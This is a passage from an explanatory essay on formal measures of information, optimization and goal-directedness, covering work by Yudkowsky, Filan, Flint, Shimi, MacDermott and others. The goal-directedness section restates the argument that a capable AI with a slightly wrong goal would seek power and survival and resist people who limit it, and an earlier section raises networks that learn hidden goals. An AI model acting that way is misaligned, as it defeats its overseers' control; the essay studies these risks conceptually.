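Mutual information also ignores how close a guess is. Suppose someone must estimate a whole number from 1 to 10. Learning whether it is odd provides exactly one bit, and so does learning whether it is above 5. Without either, the best estimate has an average squared error of 8.25. Knowing whether the number is odd reduces this only to 8, while knowing whether it is above 5 reduces it to 2. Wentworth answered that mutual information is still the right measure, but that one should apply it to more of the world. The rough height of a wall affects its shadow, the view from the next street and which bookshelves fit, whereas whether it has an odd number of bricks affects almost nothing. He later developed this idea into natural latents.

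### Measures for limited observers

The most direct repair for the hash case is to specify the observer. Xu and colleagues start with a set V of prediction methods that the observer can use. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise those methods can achieve when predicting Y without X, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest they can achieve with it. The difference is the information in X about Y that this observer can use:

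I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible method, this is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only straight-line predictions with bell-shaped errors of fixed width, it is the squared correlation multiplied by the variance of Y. Pearson's correlation is therefore the right measure for an observer who can only make straight-line predictions.

The new measure is rightly asymmetric. Cryptographers rely on functions that are easy to compute and, they believe, infeasible to reverse. The input of such a function carries plenty of usable information about the output, which carries little about the input. Computation can also create usable information, for example by decrypting a message so that someone can read it, which is impossible for mutual information under Shannon's theory. The choice of V remains open, but this seems inherent to the concept, because how much someone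 can learn depends on who they are. Researchers now apply the measure to neural networks. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a network's internal representation can have high mutual information with a variable but encode it in such a tangled form that little of that information is usable.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, divide the information in data into structure that a computationally limited observer can learn and content that looks random to it. Among programs that assign probabilities to the possible data and run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimizes the sum of its own length in bits and the average number of bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, which measures its learnable structure. The average number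 of bits needed to encode the data with that program is the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable.

Time-bounded entropy is the part that deals with cases like the hashes. For example, a pseudorandom generator might stretch a 256-bit random seed into a million bits that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. The output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits. But Finzi and colleagues proved that, for observers limited to reasonably fast programs, its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. They also proved that its epiplexity for these observers is close to a small constant, as one would hope for data that looks like noise.

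They also tested the distinction on cellular automata, rows of on-or-off cells that all update by the same simple rule. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. With rule 15, the models soon predicted almost perfectly, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. With rule 30, the models made no progress, so entropy was high and there was almost no epiplexity. With rule 54, the models kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally simple to write down, so their length wouldn't have revealed these differences.

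It is less clear that epiplexity is the only reasonable definition. Finzi and colleagues prefer their entropy to that of Xu and colleagues because the older one limits the time for making a prediction but not the time for finding a good predictor. Yet their own formal definition doesn't limit the time spent finding the best fast program either. Suppose someone encrypts a whole library with one fixed 256-bit key. The best program has the key built in, which adds only 256 bits to its length, so the library counts as largely predictable even though no observer could find the key. Their practical estimates avoid this problem by counting the resources used to train a real network. However, the simpler of their two estimation methods isn't rigorous, and the rigorous one is typically two to ten times slower. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method naturally gives the easily computed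 signal needed to train a network on epiplexity directly.

### Which way a definition errs

The commenter who proposed the hash case suggested tracking whether a definition errs toward false positives or false negatives. Correlation gives false negatives because it misses links people can use, while mutual information gives false positives because it counts links nobody can use. The commenters summed this up by placing actual information between the two, but the third row of the table shows that this can't be an inequality between numbers.

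| Pair of variables | Squared correlation | Mutual information | Can an ordinary computer use the link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and X², where X is −1, 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.918 bits | Yes |
| Hashes of X and X + 1, where X has 256 random bits | About 0 | 256 bits | No |
| A coin that lands heads 1% of the time, and an exact copy of each result | 1 | 0.08 bits | Yes |

*Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (2010) shows that the minimum mutual information implied by a given correlation depends on how each variable is distributed. Any nonzero correlation does guarantee some mutual information, and even a very simple observer can use it. If the mutual information is zero, no observer can learn anything about one variable from the other. A nonzero correlation is therefore enough to prove that a system leaks, but proving that it doesn't leak requires either zero mutual information or an argument about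 what the attacker can compute.

Some definitions are useful even though they include and exclude the wrong things in some cases. Computer scientists often treat an algorithm as practical if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n. This definition includes an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps, which is far too slow, but excludes one that takes 1.0001ⁿ steps, which is fast even when n is 100,000. It works because people rarely come across such algorithms, but it would work badly if someone were paid for every algorithm that satisfied it.

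## Optimization: bottle caps, livers and rolling balls

Many arguments about dangerous AI assume that a powerful system would optimize, which roughly means that it would keep pushing the world toward particular outcomes despite obstacles. Shannon showed how to measure the vague idea of information in bits, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, raises the hope that someone could do the same for optimization.

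### Counting bits of optimization

Yudkowsky proposed one such measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). An observer ranks all the possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, then finds the share p that are at least as good as the one that happened. The system's optimization power, in bits, is

OP = −log₂ p

If only one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one reached, the score is 10 bits. Reaching the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good.

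Suppose a machine arranges ten coins and prefers as many heads as possible. Ten heads scores 10 bits, because only one of the 1,024 possible arrangements is that good. Nine heads scores about 6.5 bits, because eleven arrangements have nine heads or more. But if the machine's preference depends only on whether the first coin is heads, ten heads scores 1 bit, because half of all arrangements are equally good. To calculate the score, observers therefore need to know what the machine prefers, which they usually have to infer from its behavior.

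Inferring a goal from a result is risky, because some possible mind would have wanted any given result, even a random-looking string of 30 coin tosses. Yudkowsky required that describing a system by its goal and its power shorten the total description of what it does, and that no better description work without mentioning goals. If a coin always lands heads, we gain nothing by adding that it wants to. In his view, it is useful to call a system an optimizer when we can't predict the steps it will take after we disturb it but can still predict a narrow final outcome. He accepted that this depends on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a person's brain like the parts of a machine, without mentioning the person's goals.

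The score also depends on what would have happened without the machine. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time when left alone, ten heads has a default probability of about 0.35 and scores only 1.5 bits. Tossing the coins is enough to find their default, but the default for a whole world is much harder to determine. One commenter on the 2023 review thought this was essentially the entire problem. The commenter also imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores far more bits, though both are equally easy to press.

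In the same discussion, Altair said that Yudkowsky's formula measures the amount of optimization but doesn't define optimization, just as length measures an object without defining "object". He defines optimization as a system's state moving up some ordering of states. People often confuse defining optimization with measuring it, but separating the two doesn't answer the buttons example, which is an objection to the measure.

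A high score can be evidence against an optimizer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that if any optimizer would score at least 100 bits, a score of 10 bits is evidence that none was at work, even though a score that high would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

The 2023 review also tries to account for the sizes of preferences, not just their order. Coming second out of three should count for more if second place is almost as good as first. One candidate formula replaces the share of outcomes with a share of expected utility, measured from the worst possible outcome. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and the system reaches the best, that outcome accounts for two thirds of the total, so the score is 0.58 bits. Adding a fourth outcome with utility −1,000 that never happens raises the score to 1.58 bits, although nothing about the system or its surroundings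 has changed. The review ends without a satisfactory formula.

### The bottle cap and the liver

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), the alignment researcher Daniel Filan looked for counterexamples to a broader family of definitions, in which he included Yudkowsky's. By these definitions, a system optimizes a goal to the extent that things turn out much better for that goal than they would if the system didn't exist or acted randomly.

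Filan worried that someone might train a neural network to control a machine without realizing that the network had learned to optimize for a goal of its own, one that only happened to match the training reward so far. He wanted a definition that people could apply to a program's source code before running it. A definition that relies on an observer's inability to predict the program can't do this, since anyone with the source code can compute what the program will do.

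Filan's first counterexample, which he credits largely to the researcher Abram Demski, is the cap on a bottle of water. Water that would otherwise evaporate or spill stays in much more reliably with the cap on, so the comparison counts the cap as optimizing for water in the bottle. Filan considers this a false positive, because the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed for the purpose.

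Yudkowsky's extra condition excludes the bottle cap, since "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than one that mentions goals. Filan was uneasy about the condition because a program might optimize badly in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its code, and it should surely still count as an optimizer. But he admitted that the condition weakened his example, so he added a second one that is harder to describe mechanically.

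Filan's liver is a complicated organ, and if it vanished or behaved very differently, he would die and stop earning, which would lower his bank balance. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. By the comparison, his liver is therefore optimizing his bank balance, but it seems much more accurate to say that it breaks down waste products and makes proteins and digestive chemicals.

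Commenters proposed several repairs:

- **Look for an optimizer further back.** Designers made the cap and evolution made the liver, so perhaps the comparison detects things that are "downstream" of an optimizer. Filan answered that this would put the Earth's crust downstream of something that optimizes for the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be fewer hotels without a crust. The commenter then added that the optimizer must also have caused the thing in question.
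- **Follow the chain of effects.** The liver affects the bank balance only by affecting health, so we should call it a health optimizer. But the same reasoning can continue to the liver's exact chemical effects, and then everything optimizes for precisely what it does. The commenter wanted a penalty for complicated descriptions to stop this, and suspected that the right stopping point would differ between a doctor and a layperson.
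- **Require sensing and choice.** An optimizer must detect the state of something, have at least two possible actions, and connect the two in a way that tends to serve a goal. The cap detects nothing, and the liver detects the state of the blood but not of the bank account. Bubbles rising through water are a doubtful case, because it is unclear whether they have the "option" of going elsewhere.
- **Vary the surroundings.** Imagine a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, determined to stay on its bottle. It would succeed in far more situations than an ordinary cap, including ones where people tried to remove it. Someone objected that a boulder also outlasts people in many situations, so the result depends on which situations we count.

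Another commenter argued that there was nothing to define, because "optimizer" is just a label for things we don't understand. The commenter's example was the bubbles in a boiling pot, which grow, split, merge and die much as bacteria do, but we understand the physics, so nobody thinks of them as agents. Filan replied that he could fully understand a system running a simple trial-and-error algorithm and still think of it as optimizing. This seems right, and it refutes the strong form of the claim, because programmers write optimization algorithms all the time and know exactly how they work.

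Filan suspected that a good definition would refer to a system's internal workings. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines optimizers this way, which excludes the bottle cap because the cap doesn't run an optimization algorithm. In a later review of his own post, Filan still believed that agency was a mechanical fact about a system, but as far as he knew, nobody had developed a definition that would let people check a program for agency.

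### The Go player and the master

The cap and the liver are both false positives. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan added a false negative, adapted from a famous kind of thought experiment about moral responsibility. Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided not to. Most people still hold her responsible, even though she could not have done otherwise.

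In Filan's version, a fairly good player is trying to win a game of Go. He imagines the consequences of various moves and picks those that improve his chances. Shin Jinseo, one of the world's best players, is standing behind him without his knowledge. If the player vanished or started making terrible moves, Shin would take over and play even better, so removing the player makes his side more likely to win. If optimization is judged by comparing outcomes with and without him, he is not optimizing for a win, and may even be optimizing for a loss.

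One commenter replied that if he only wanted his side to win, he should have let Shin play. His goal might be to win by himself, and he is doing well at that. However, he doesn't know that Shin is there, so he can't be choosing to do without him. The commenter recognized this and gave a purer case. Alice has lived all her life in a room with a button, and people have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings. In fact, pressing it destroys them. If we inferred her goal only from the results, we would conclude that she wants to destroy paintings. To infer her goal correctly, we would have to compare outcomes across the situations she might reasonably think she is in, which requires knowing what she believes.

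Together these cases make it hard to fix the comparison by adjusting a threshold, because a stricter threshold might exclude the bottle cap but would not include the Go player.

### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint took a different approach in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He didn't ask which object does the optimizing. He considered everything together, including both the builders and the house, and asked how the whole system changes over time. His definition has three parts:

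- The **target set** is a set of configurations that the system tends to reach, such as those in which the house matches its blueprint.
- The **basin of attraction** is a larger set of configurations from which it tends to get there, such as those with living builders and usable materials.
- A **perturbation** is a disturbance from outside while the process is under way. The system must still tend toward the same target set afterwards.

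If someone removes a wall from the building site overnight, the builders put it back. They can't recover if someone scrambles their atoms, because that takes the system out of its basin of attraction, which Flint calls the death of an optimizing system.

He describes such systems along three dimensions. **Robustness** is how many kinds of perturbation a system can withstand, and how large they can be. A self-driving car can withstand being moved to another part of the road, but not changes to critical parts of its software. **Duality** is how clearly we can separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on. A robot moving a vase is highly dualistic, while a tree is not, because no part of it does the growing for the rest. **Retargetability** is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells might make the robot put the vase somewhere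 else, but no such change will make a ball roll to a different place. To give a tree differently shaped leaves, someone would have to edit the DNA in all its cells.

Flint then applied the definition to a series of cases:

| System | Target set | Is it an optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|
| A ball in a valley | The ball at the bottom | Yes, but it withstands only changes in the ball's position and speed |
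| The same ball, with a robot that wants it at the bottom | The ball at the bottom | Yes, and it can also get past barriers, but small changes to the robot's code can ruin it |
| A tree in a sealed plot | The tree at its full size | Yes, and it can even regrow from a stump |
| Billiard balls in motion | None | No, since moving one ball changes where they all stop |
| A satellite in orbit | None | No, since a push puts it in a new orbit and it doesn't return |
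| A bottle of water with a cap | The water in the bottle | No, since water outside the bottle doesn't go back in |
| The whole universe | Maximum disorder | No, or only extremely weakly, since nearly all possible configurations are already in the target set |

Under the definition, a capped bottle of water is clearly not an optimizing system. Flint gives two reasons, which he says are really the same. The first is that the basin of attraction is no larger than the target set, because both consist of the configurations with the water inside. The second is that if a water molecule gets out, nothing brings it back. The second is more convincing because it describes what the system does, while the first depends on where Flint chose to draw the basin. One commenter imagined a cap that lets water molecules into the bottle but not out. In a sealed room, all the water would eventually collect in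 the bottle, so this should count as an optimizing system. It would still fail by the first reason if someone defined the basin as only the configurations with the water already inside.

Flint says that a person trying to make money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimizing system, and that the liver is one of the parts it needs. He doesn't say whether the liver itself is an optimizer. Asking whether it is "the" optimizer is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. He concludes that "is X an optimizer?" doesn't always have an answer and that we should ask about whole systems instead, which in Lakatos's terms replaces the concept.

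Filan replied that he had only been asking whether his liver optimized his income, and that his answer was no. He thought it clearly optimized some other things, since it reliably performs its tasks and keeps the body stable. Flint's approach doesn't explain why the liver doesn't optimize his income. It also gives little help with Filan's original problem of determining whether a particular neural network optimizes before connecting it to anything.

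The Go player raises the same difficulty. Filan thought Flint's definition handles the case correctly, at least against a weaker opponent, because the player would recover from small setbacks and still tend to win. That works if the system consists of the player, the opponent and the board. If the system also includes Shin, it tends toward a win whether the player thinks hard or falls asleep, so we can no longer learn anything about the player from the definition.

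### Checking the square-root program

Flint's first example is a short program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it continues from the new number and reaches the same answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong result. Flint writes that the initial guess can be any number, and he takes the basin to be every number the computer can represent.

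This is easy to check by hand. The slope of (x² − 2)² is 4x(x² − 2), and the program subtracts 0.001 times the slope at each step. The new guess is therefore

x − 0.004x(x² − 2) = x(1.008 − 0.004x²)

| Starting guess | After one step | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004 | √2 |
| 3 | 2.916 | √2 |
| −1 | −1.004 | −√2 |
| 0 | The program stops | 0 |
| 17 | −2.516 | −√2 |
| 22 | −20.416 | √2 |
| 100 | −3,899.2 | None |

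From −1, the program finds the other square root of 2. At 0, the program stops because the slope is zero, but this is the top of a small hill between two valleys, where a ball could also balance. From 17, the first step is so large that it jumps across zero and lands in the wrong valley. From 22, it jumps across zero twice and ends up in the right one. From 100, each jump is larger than the last. The third guess is about 237 million, and the program crashes on its sixth pass because the numbers are too large to handle.

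The boundary is at √502, or about 22.4, where the expression in brackets equals −1 and the guess jumps back and forth between 22.4 and −22.4. Beyond this boundary, the guess grows in size without limit. Making the step ten times smaller would move the boundary to about 70.7, but the program would take roughly ten times as long to settle.

Flint also writes that the final answer will be identical to the last digit if the program has time to converge fully. The printed code stops slightly early, once the slope is below 10⁻⁸. Because it approaches √2 from below if it starts at 1 and from above if it starts at 3, the two answers differ in the ninth decimal place. When a reader asked about the last digit, Flint agreed that most numerical algorithms are not quite as stable as he had claimed.

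All of this is consistent with his definition, which doesn't require a basin to include everything. The target set can be √2 and −√2, and the basin can be the numbers between −22.4 and 22.4, except 0 and some isolated numbers that lead exactly to 0. But after a perturbation that looks harmless, such as overwriting the guess with 100, the program never reaches the target set. If the basin of a program this short is so easy to misjudge, claims about the basin of a trained network or an economy need much more support than a plausible description.

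### Who chooses the target?

Flint's negative verdicts depend on which target he considered. He says that moving billiard balls have no target set because a nudge changes where they stop, but they always stop somewhere. If the target set is "every ball is at rest", it is tiny compared with all the ways the balls could be moving, and the table still reaches it after a nudge. Similarly, drag from the thin upper atmosphere eventually brings down a low satellite, so one commenter described it as optimizing for being a scorched pile of junk on the Earth's surface. Flint is also inconsistent about the satellite, since he first says it has no target set, then near the end of the essay uses a satellite in orbit to illustrate a repeating target set.

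The choice of configurations is also a problem if we measure optimization by how small the target is compared with the basin. A program that keeps setting a variable to 0 has one target out of 256 possibilities if the variable has 8 bits, and one out of about 18 quintillion if it has 64. By this measure, the second program is a vastly stronger optimizer, though its task is no harder.

Flint's definition also has false negatives. One commenter described a program that minimizes a function in a single pass, using algebra to find the points where the slope is zero. For Flint's function, these are 0, √2 and −√2, and the program keeps a point where the function is lowest. It solves the same problem as the gradual version, but it gives the wrong answer if someone overwrites a number halfway through. Flint's definition excludes this program because it never moves toward a target, although textbooks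 would call it optimization.

Another commenter wanted the definition to include someone whose only goal is to travel as fast as possible. Such a person always tries to go faster, so they have no target set of states to reach. The commenter suggested replacing the target set with a utility function that the system tends to increase. Flint worried that every system would then count, because we can always invent a function that rises along whatever path the system takes. He also wanted to keep the idea that an optimizing system gets back on track when something disturbs it. They discussed a rock that sits still in a box in an otherwise empty universe. The only function that describes it rates every state equally, and Flint agreed that this should count as zero optimization. But he didn't know how to measure optimization in general without going back to fixed targets.

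### Accepting the rolling ball

Flint's definition was supposed to exclude bottle caps, but a reader later pointed out that water in an upturned cap evaporates, so the cap tends toward being dry from many different starting points. Excluding processes that increase disorder doesn't solve this problem, because people and robots also increase the disorder of their surroundings by giving off heat.

Flint pointed out that his example was about a bottle with its cap on, where spilled water doesn't return. But he accepted that a container designed to evaporate water from wherever someone poured it and condense it in the middle would be an optimizing system, like a ball rolling downhill, without anything resembling agency. He gave the same answer about a large black hole that swallows the galaxy around it.

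Dovetail's researchers later chose to count any system with an attractor as an optimizer, while treating agents as the more interesting kind. "Attractor" is the standard mathematical term for what Flint calls a target set. Dovetail's wiki page *Defining optimization* says that there is still no accepted formal definition and that most attempts include systems with attractors. In Dovetail's terminology, an optimizing system is one that moves up a given ordering of states. The bottle cap remains on the wiki's list of difficult cases.

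Altair defends the same choice in *Draft introduction to optimization* (2023). He imagines sending space probes to a planet covered in fog. They land all over the surface but then roll into clusters, because the planet is full of craters. He compares this with a rocket that carries samples from the planet back to Earth. Both systems reach unusual states, but the rocket works only if thousands of parts are exactly right, whereas almost any probe will roll into a crater. Altair expects the dangerous systems to be agents, but he thinks they will be easier to understand once people agree on the simpler and broader category.

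With this choice, the rolling ball is no longer a counterexample, but "optimizing" is also no longer much of a warning. A critical reviewer of Flint's essay argues that if we talk only about the risks of optimization, we must include pandemics, runaway global warming and the collapse of the vacuum in a particle accelerator, which require completely different solutions. The reviewer thinks agency is optimization plus learning, because an agent can steer many different worlds toward its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. A ball that reaches the bottom of its own valley isn't an agent in this sense, because it can't learn its way around another landscape.

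Researchers who study agency in living things have the same concern about the concept of agency. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that the concept no longer distinguishes anything if it applies whenever an observer can identify a state that a system prefers.

Altair instead draws the line at choices between uncertain outcomes. An ordering of outcomes doesn't settle whether a gamble is worth taking, as with the choice between tossing a coin and cancelling the toss. An agent that plans ahead therefore needs a utility function, but a ball never has to evaluate a gamble. Altair believes the same is true of natural selection and of Flint's square-root program, which only goes downhill, though he doesn't rule out redescribing them as maximizing expected utility.

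## Goal-directedness: from intuition to a number

People who worry about powerful AI often argue that a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would find money, computing power and its own survival useful for that goal, and would work against anyone who tried to limit them. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, pointed out that this argument applies only to systems that pursue goals, and that nobody had shown that a competent system must pursue goals. If people could build capable systems that aren't goal-directed, they might avoid the danger. But Shah had only intuitions about which systems are goal-directed.

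### Five tests for a definition

Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed the literature for such intuitions, so that they could test proposed definitions against them. They didn't necessarily share the intuitions, which fell under five topics:

- **Goals.** A definition must not let every utility function count as a goal. Otherwise, as Flint worried about optimization, every system would qualify. A robot that only twitches, for example, perfectly maximizes a function that gives 1 to twitching and 0 to everything else.
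- **Explanation.** The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we are right to attribute beliefs and desires to a system when this helps us predict it. The more goal-directed a system is, the more a goal should improve on a mechanical explanation.
- **Generalization.** A system with a goal adapts when circumstances change, whereas a habit carries on regardless.
- **Far-sightedness.** Writers on alignment, though few others, associate goal-directedness with caring about distant effects.
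- **Competence.** A definition has to take a position on how goal-directedness relates to reaching a goal at all, and to reaching it efficiently.

Laurent Orseau and two colleagues had already tried the explanation test in small grid worlds. They compared how well a path could be explained as the movement of an "agent" with a goal or of a mechanical "device". A path that ran in circles looked like a device's, while one that went straight to a particular spot looked like an agent's.

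### Shimi's numbers and Wentworth's objection

In 2021 Shimi proposed to summarize everything a system would do, in every environment under study, with a few numbers. For him, a goal was a set of states to reach in each environment. He excluded goals so complicated that they merely recorded what the system does, and gave each remaining goal four numbers:

- **Complexity** is the length of the shortest program that specifies the goal.
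- **Generalization** is how often the system reaches the goal when that is possible, minus a correction for goals that random behavior would soon reach anyway.
- **Efficiency** compares the number of steps an optimal policy would take with the number the system takes.
- **Explainability** is how closely the system's actions match those favoured by a policy trained to reach the goal.

Another number, the same for all goals, recorded how well a simple mechanical model predicts the system.

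Shimi called these numbers "sufficient statistics". In statistics, this means a summary that keeps all the information in the data that is relevant to a question. For example, if we want to know a coin's bias, the numbers of heads and tails are sufficient, because their order tells us nothing more about it. Wentworth objected that Shimi had given reasons to think his numbers were relevant, but no argument that they captured everything relevant.

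He also found a fault in the explainability formula. Adding the same constant to the value of every action changed the score, even though it leaves the system's preferences unchanged. Any formula that measures a shortfall as a fraction of the best value has this problem. If the best action is worth 10 and the system picks one worth 9, the shortfall is 10%. Adding 90 to both values reduces it to 1%.

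Wentworth concluded that the numbers were proxies, and that anyone optimizing for a high explainability score could get one by adding a large constant. Shimi came to agree, and went back to look for arguments that would leave only one possible formula.

### How well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula that avoids this fault. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, and it measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it optimizes a utility function U than by guessing uniformly among its options. The calculation has four steps:

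1. Choose the decisions to explain and the utility function U, and work out how the decisions affect U.
2. For each average utility the system could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This covers bunglers as well as experts, and assumes nothing about them except how well they do.
3. Among these policies, pick the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Compare its predictions with a uniform guess.

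For a single decision, the policies in the second step have the form

P(a) = exp(β U(a)) / Σ exp(β U(a′))

where U(a) is the expected utility of action a and the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β says how strongly utility governs the choice. If β is 0 the choice is random, if it is large the system nearly always takes the best action, and if it is negative the system tends to avoid the best action. With n options, the score in bits is the average of log₂(n × P(chosen action)) for the best-fitting β. If there are several decisions, their scores add up.

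The standard example is a mouse that smells cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or right, and then goes left or right. Let U be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. A mouse that goes to the cheese nine times in ten fits a policy with P = 0.9, so its score is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits. This equals the divergence of a coin with a 0.9 probability of heads from a fair coin.

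| What the mouse does | Score | Signed score |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 bit | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese nine times in ten | 0.53 bits | 0.53 |
| Goes to the cheese half the time, at random | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese one time in ten | 0.53 bits | −0.53 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 1 bit | −1 |
| Always turns left | 0 | 0 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it, so the measure fails Shimi's check that a formula should distinguish a goal from its opposite. MacDermott and colleagues say in a footnote that the score reflects how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. For anyone who disagrees, they offer a signed version, which is negative when the system does worse than random choice. They kept the unsigned version for simplicity, but anyone who wants to know whether a machine protects people or harms them will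 need the sign.

The last mouse is perfectly predictable, but it scores 0 because knowing where the cheese is doesn't help us predict what the mouse will do, which seems right. If U instead depended on where the mouse ends up, the mouse would score 1 bit. Any system that never acts at random, like the twitching robot, gets the maximum score for some utility function over its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend measuring goals about things other than a system's actions, and say that scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little.

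They proved several properties of the measure:

- Adding a constant to U, or multiplying U by any number except 0, leaves the score unchanged. The measure therefore passes the test that Shimi's formula failed. The number can be negative, which is why seeking and avoiding score the same.
- A system that chooses uniformly at random scores 0. A system whose policy is the only optimal one gets the maximum, which is log₂ n for each decision.
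- A system scores 0 for anything it cannot influence.
- If a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, its score for the earlier outcome is at least as high. We therefore don't have to look far into the future to find evidence of a long-term goal.

### Trying the old cases on the new measure

The counterexamples to earlier definitions of optimization are a good test of this one. Suppose a bottle cap has two options, staying on and coming off. It always stays on, which keeps the water in, so it scores the full 1 bit. If we describe it as having only one option, it scores 0, since log₂ 1 = 0. The formula doesn't determine which description is right. Filan's liver also scores 1 bit for his bank balance if its options are working and failing.

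Both false positives arise because the measure compares the goal only with a uniform guess. The explanation test in the literature review and Yudkowsky's condition on optimizers would also compare the goal with the best mechanical explanation.

The Go player is a harder case. Suppose he always picks a good move over a terrible one. The good move wins with probability 0.6, but after the terrible one, Shin Jinseo would take over and win with probability 0.99. The player's signed score for winning is then −1, as if he were trying to lose. This happens because the score is calculated from the actual effects of his moves, while he chooses them by the effects he expects.

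MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in a 4-by-10 grid, where a system had to get from one corner to another without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes pushed it toward the edge. The optimal policy scored 37.8 nats for the true goal (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while one that acted at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4. The drop is probably so steep because the policies in the second step make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas random slips are equally common everywhere.

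In another experiment, they made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four. The optimal policy's score for the true goal fell to 18.9, because more policies now did well, which made success weaker evidence of a goal. They also used a neural network to search for the utility function that gave the highest score, and this score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the goal of reaching those squares predicted its behavior better than the goal it had been optimized for.

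The measure does badly on the generalization test. It uses only the situations a system encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest changing the environment to see which goals still predict the behavior, but they leave this for later work.

### The missing cheese, the stone and the black hole

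Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, attacked the measure with variations on the mouse.

In one case, there is no cheese. Every path is then equally good, so Rajcic and Søgaard argue that wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing the cheese, and that any agent counts as directed toward anything beyond its influence. In another, a stone that cannot move replaces the mouse. The original paper already answers both, because a system scores 0 for what it cannot influence. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this probably covers the stone, but they reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest possible score in the grid without cheese, so every behavior there is equally goal-directed. That is true, but it only means that a grid without cheese provides no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese. It may still want cheese, which we could test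 by adding some to the grid.

Their next case replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the answer depends on what it means to affect the utility function, since the mouse's choices do lead to different states along the way. But the proof for the previous cases needs only that all policies achieve the same average utility, which is true here, so the score is again 0. With a different goal, where U also rewards reaching the black hole quickly, a mouse that runs straight in could score above 0.

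The method has real difficulty with two mice that smell the same cheese and watch each other. If each mouse's decision depends on the other's, the causal diagram contains a loop, which the method doesn't allow. We can remove the loop by modelling time, so that each mouse reacts to the other's last move, and then treat the second mouse's habits as part of the first's environment. This gives a score, but it assumes that the second mouse would keep those habits whatever the first one did. A mouse that walks away from the cheese might be bluffing or might just have a poor sense of smell, and the right response depends on what each mouse expects of the other. Methods from game theory can represent this, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

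They also ask **how finely to specify a goal**. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might want to eat now or only to claim the cheese for later. If all the cheese it has seen was yellow, "get cheese" and "get something yellow" both score 1 bit. An experimenter can separate them by putting white cheese on one side and a yellow sponge on the other. But such distinctions are endless, and the formula gives no way to choose which to test. The same problem arose in the widened cliff grid, where a narrower goal that nobody had specified fitted the policy better than the true one.

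### Does the answer depend on who asks?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score reflects how well a chosen model fits a system rather than a property of the system. They add that Dennett's view allows several equally good interpretations of the same behavior, so a measure based on it can't single out one as true.

The argument shows that the score depends on choices, but people who agree on the options, the utility function and the environment will all calculate the same number, so the score is not a matter of opinion. Usable information likewise depends on the observer without being a matter of opinion. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the measure this way, saying that it makes the interpretation explicit. It also warns that a high score shows only that maximizing some utility function predicts the system's behavior well, not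 that the function is the system's own.

For safety, that warning matters more than the word "objective". People who fear a goal-directed machine want to know what it will do in situations it hasn't met, and two goals with equal scores today can lead to very different behavior in those situations. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather watch systems interact in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence. But someone would still have to decide what counts as persistence and what the system is persisting toward. Rajcic and Søgaard admit that simulations can also go out of date as people use AI in new ways. They don't object to using the measures as practical tools if researchers are open about the assumptions behind them.

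### Separating willingness from ability

A low score can mean that a system isn't pursuing a goal or is bad at reaching it. Suppose a mouse with a cold smells the right direction only 80% of the time, but always follows its nose. An observer who records only the cheese's location will score the mouse at 0.28 bits, even though it is doing its best.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure willingness alone. They compare a system's performance with the best that its own abilities would allow:

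goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (best its abilities allow − random)

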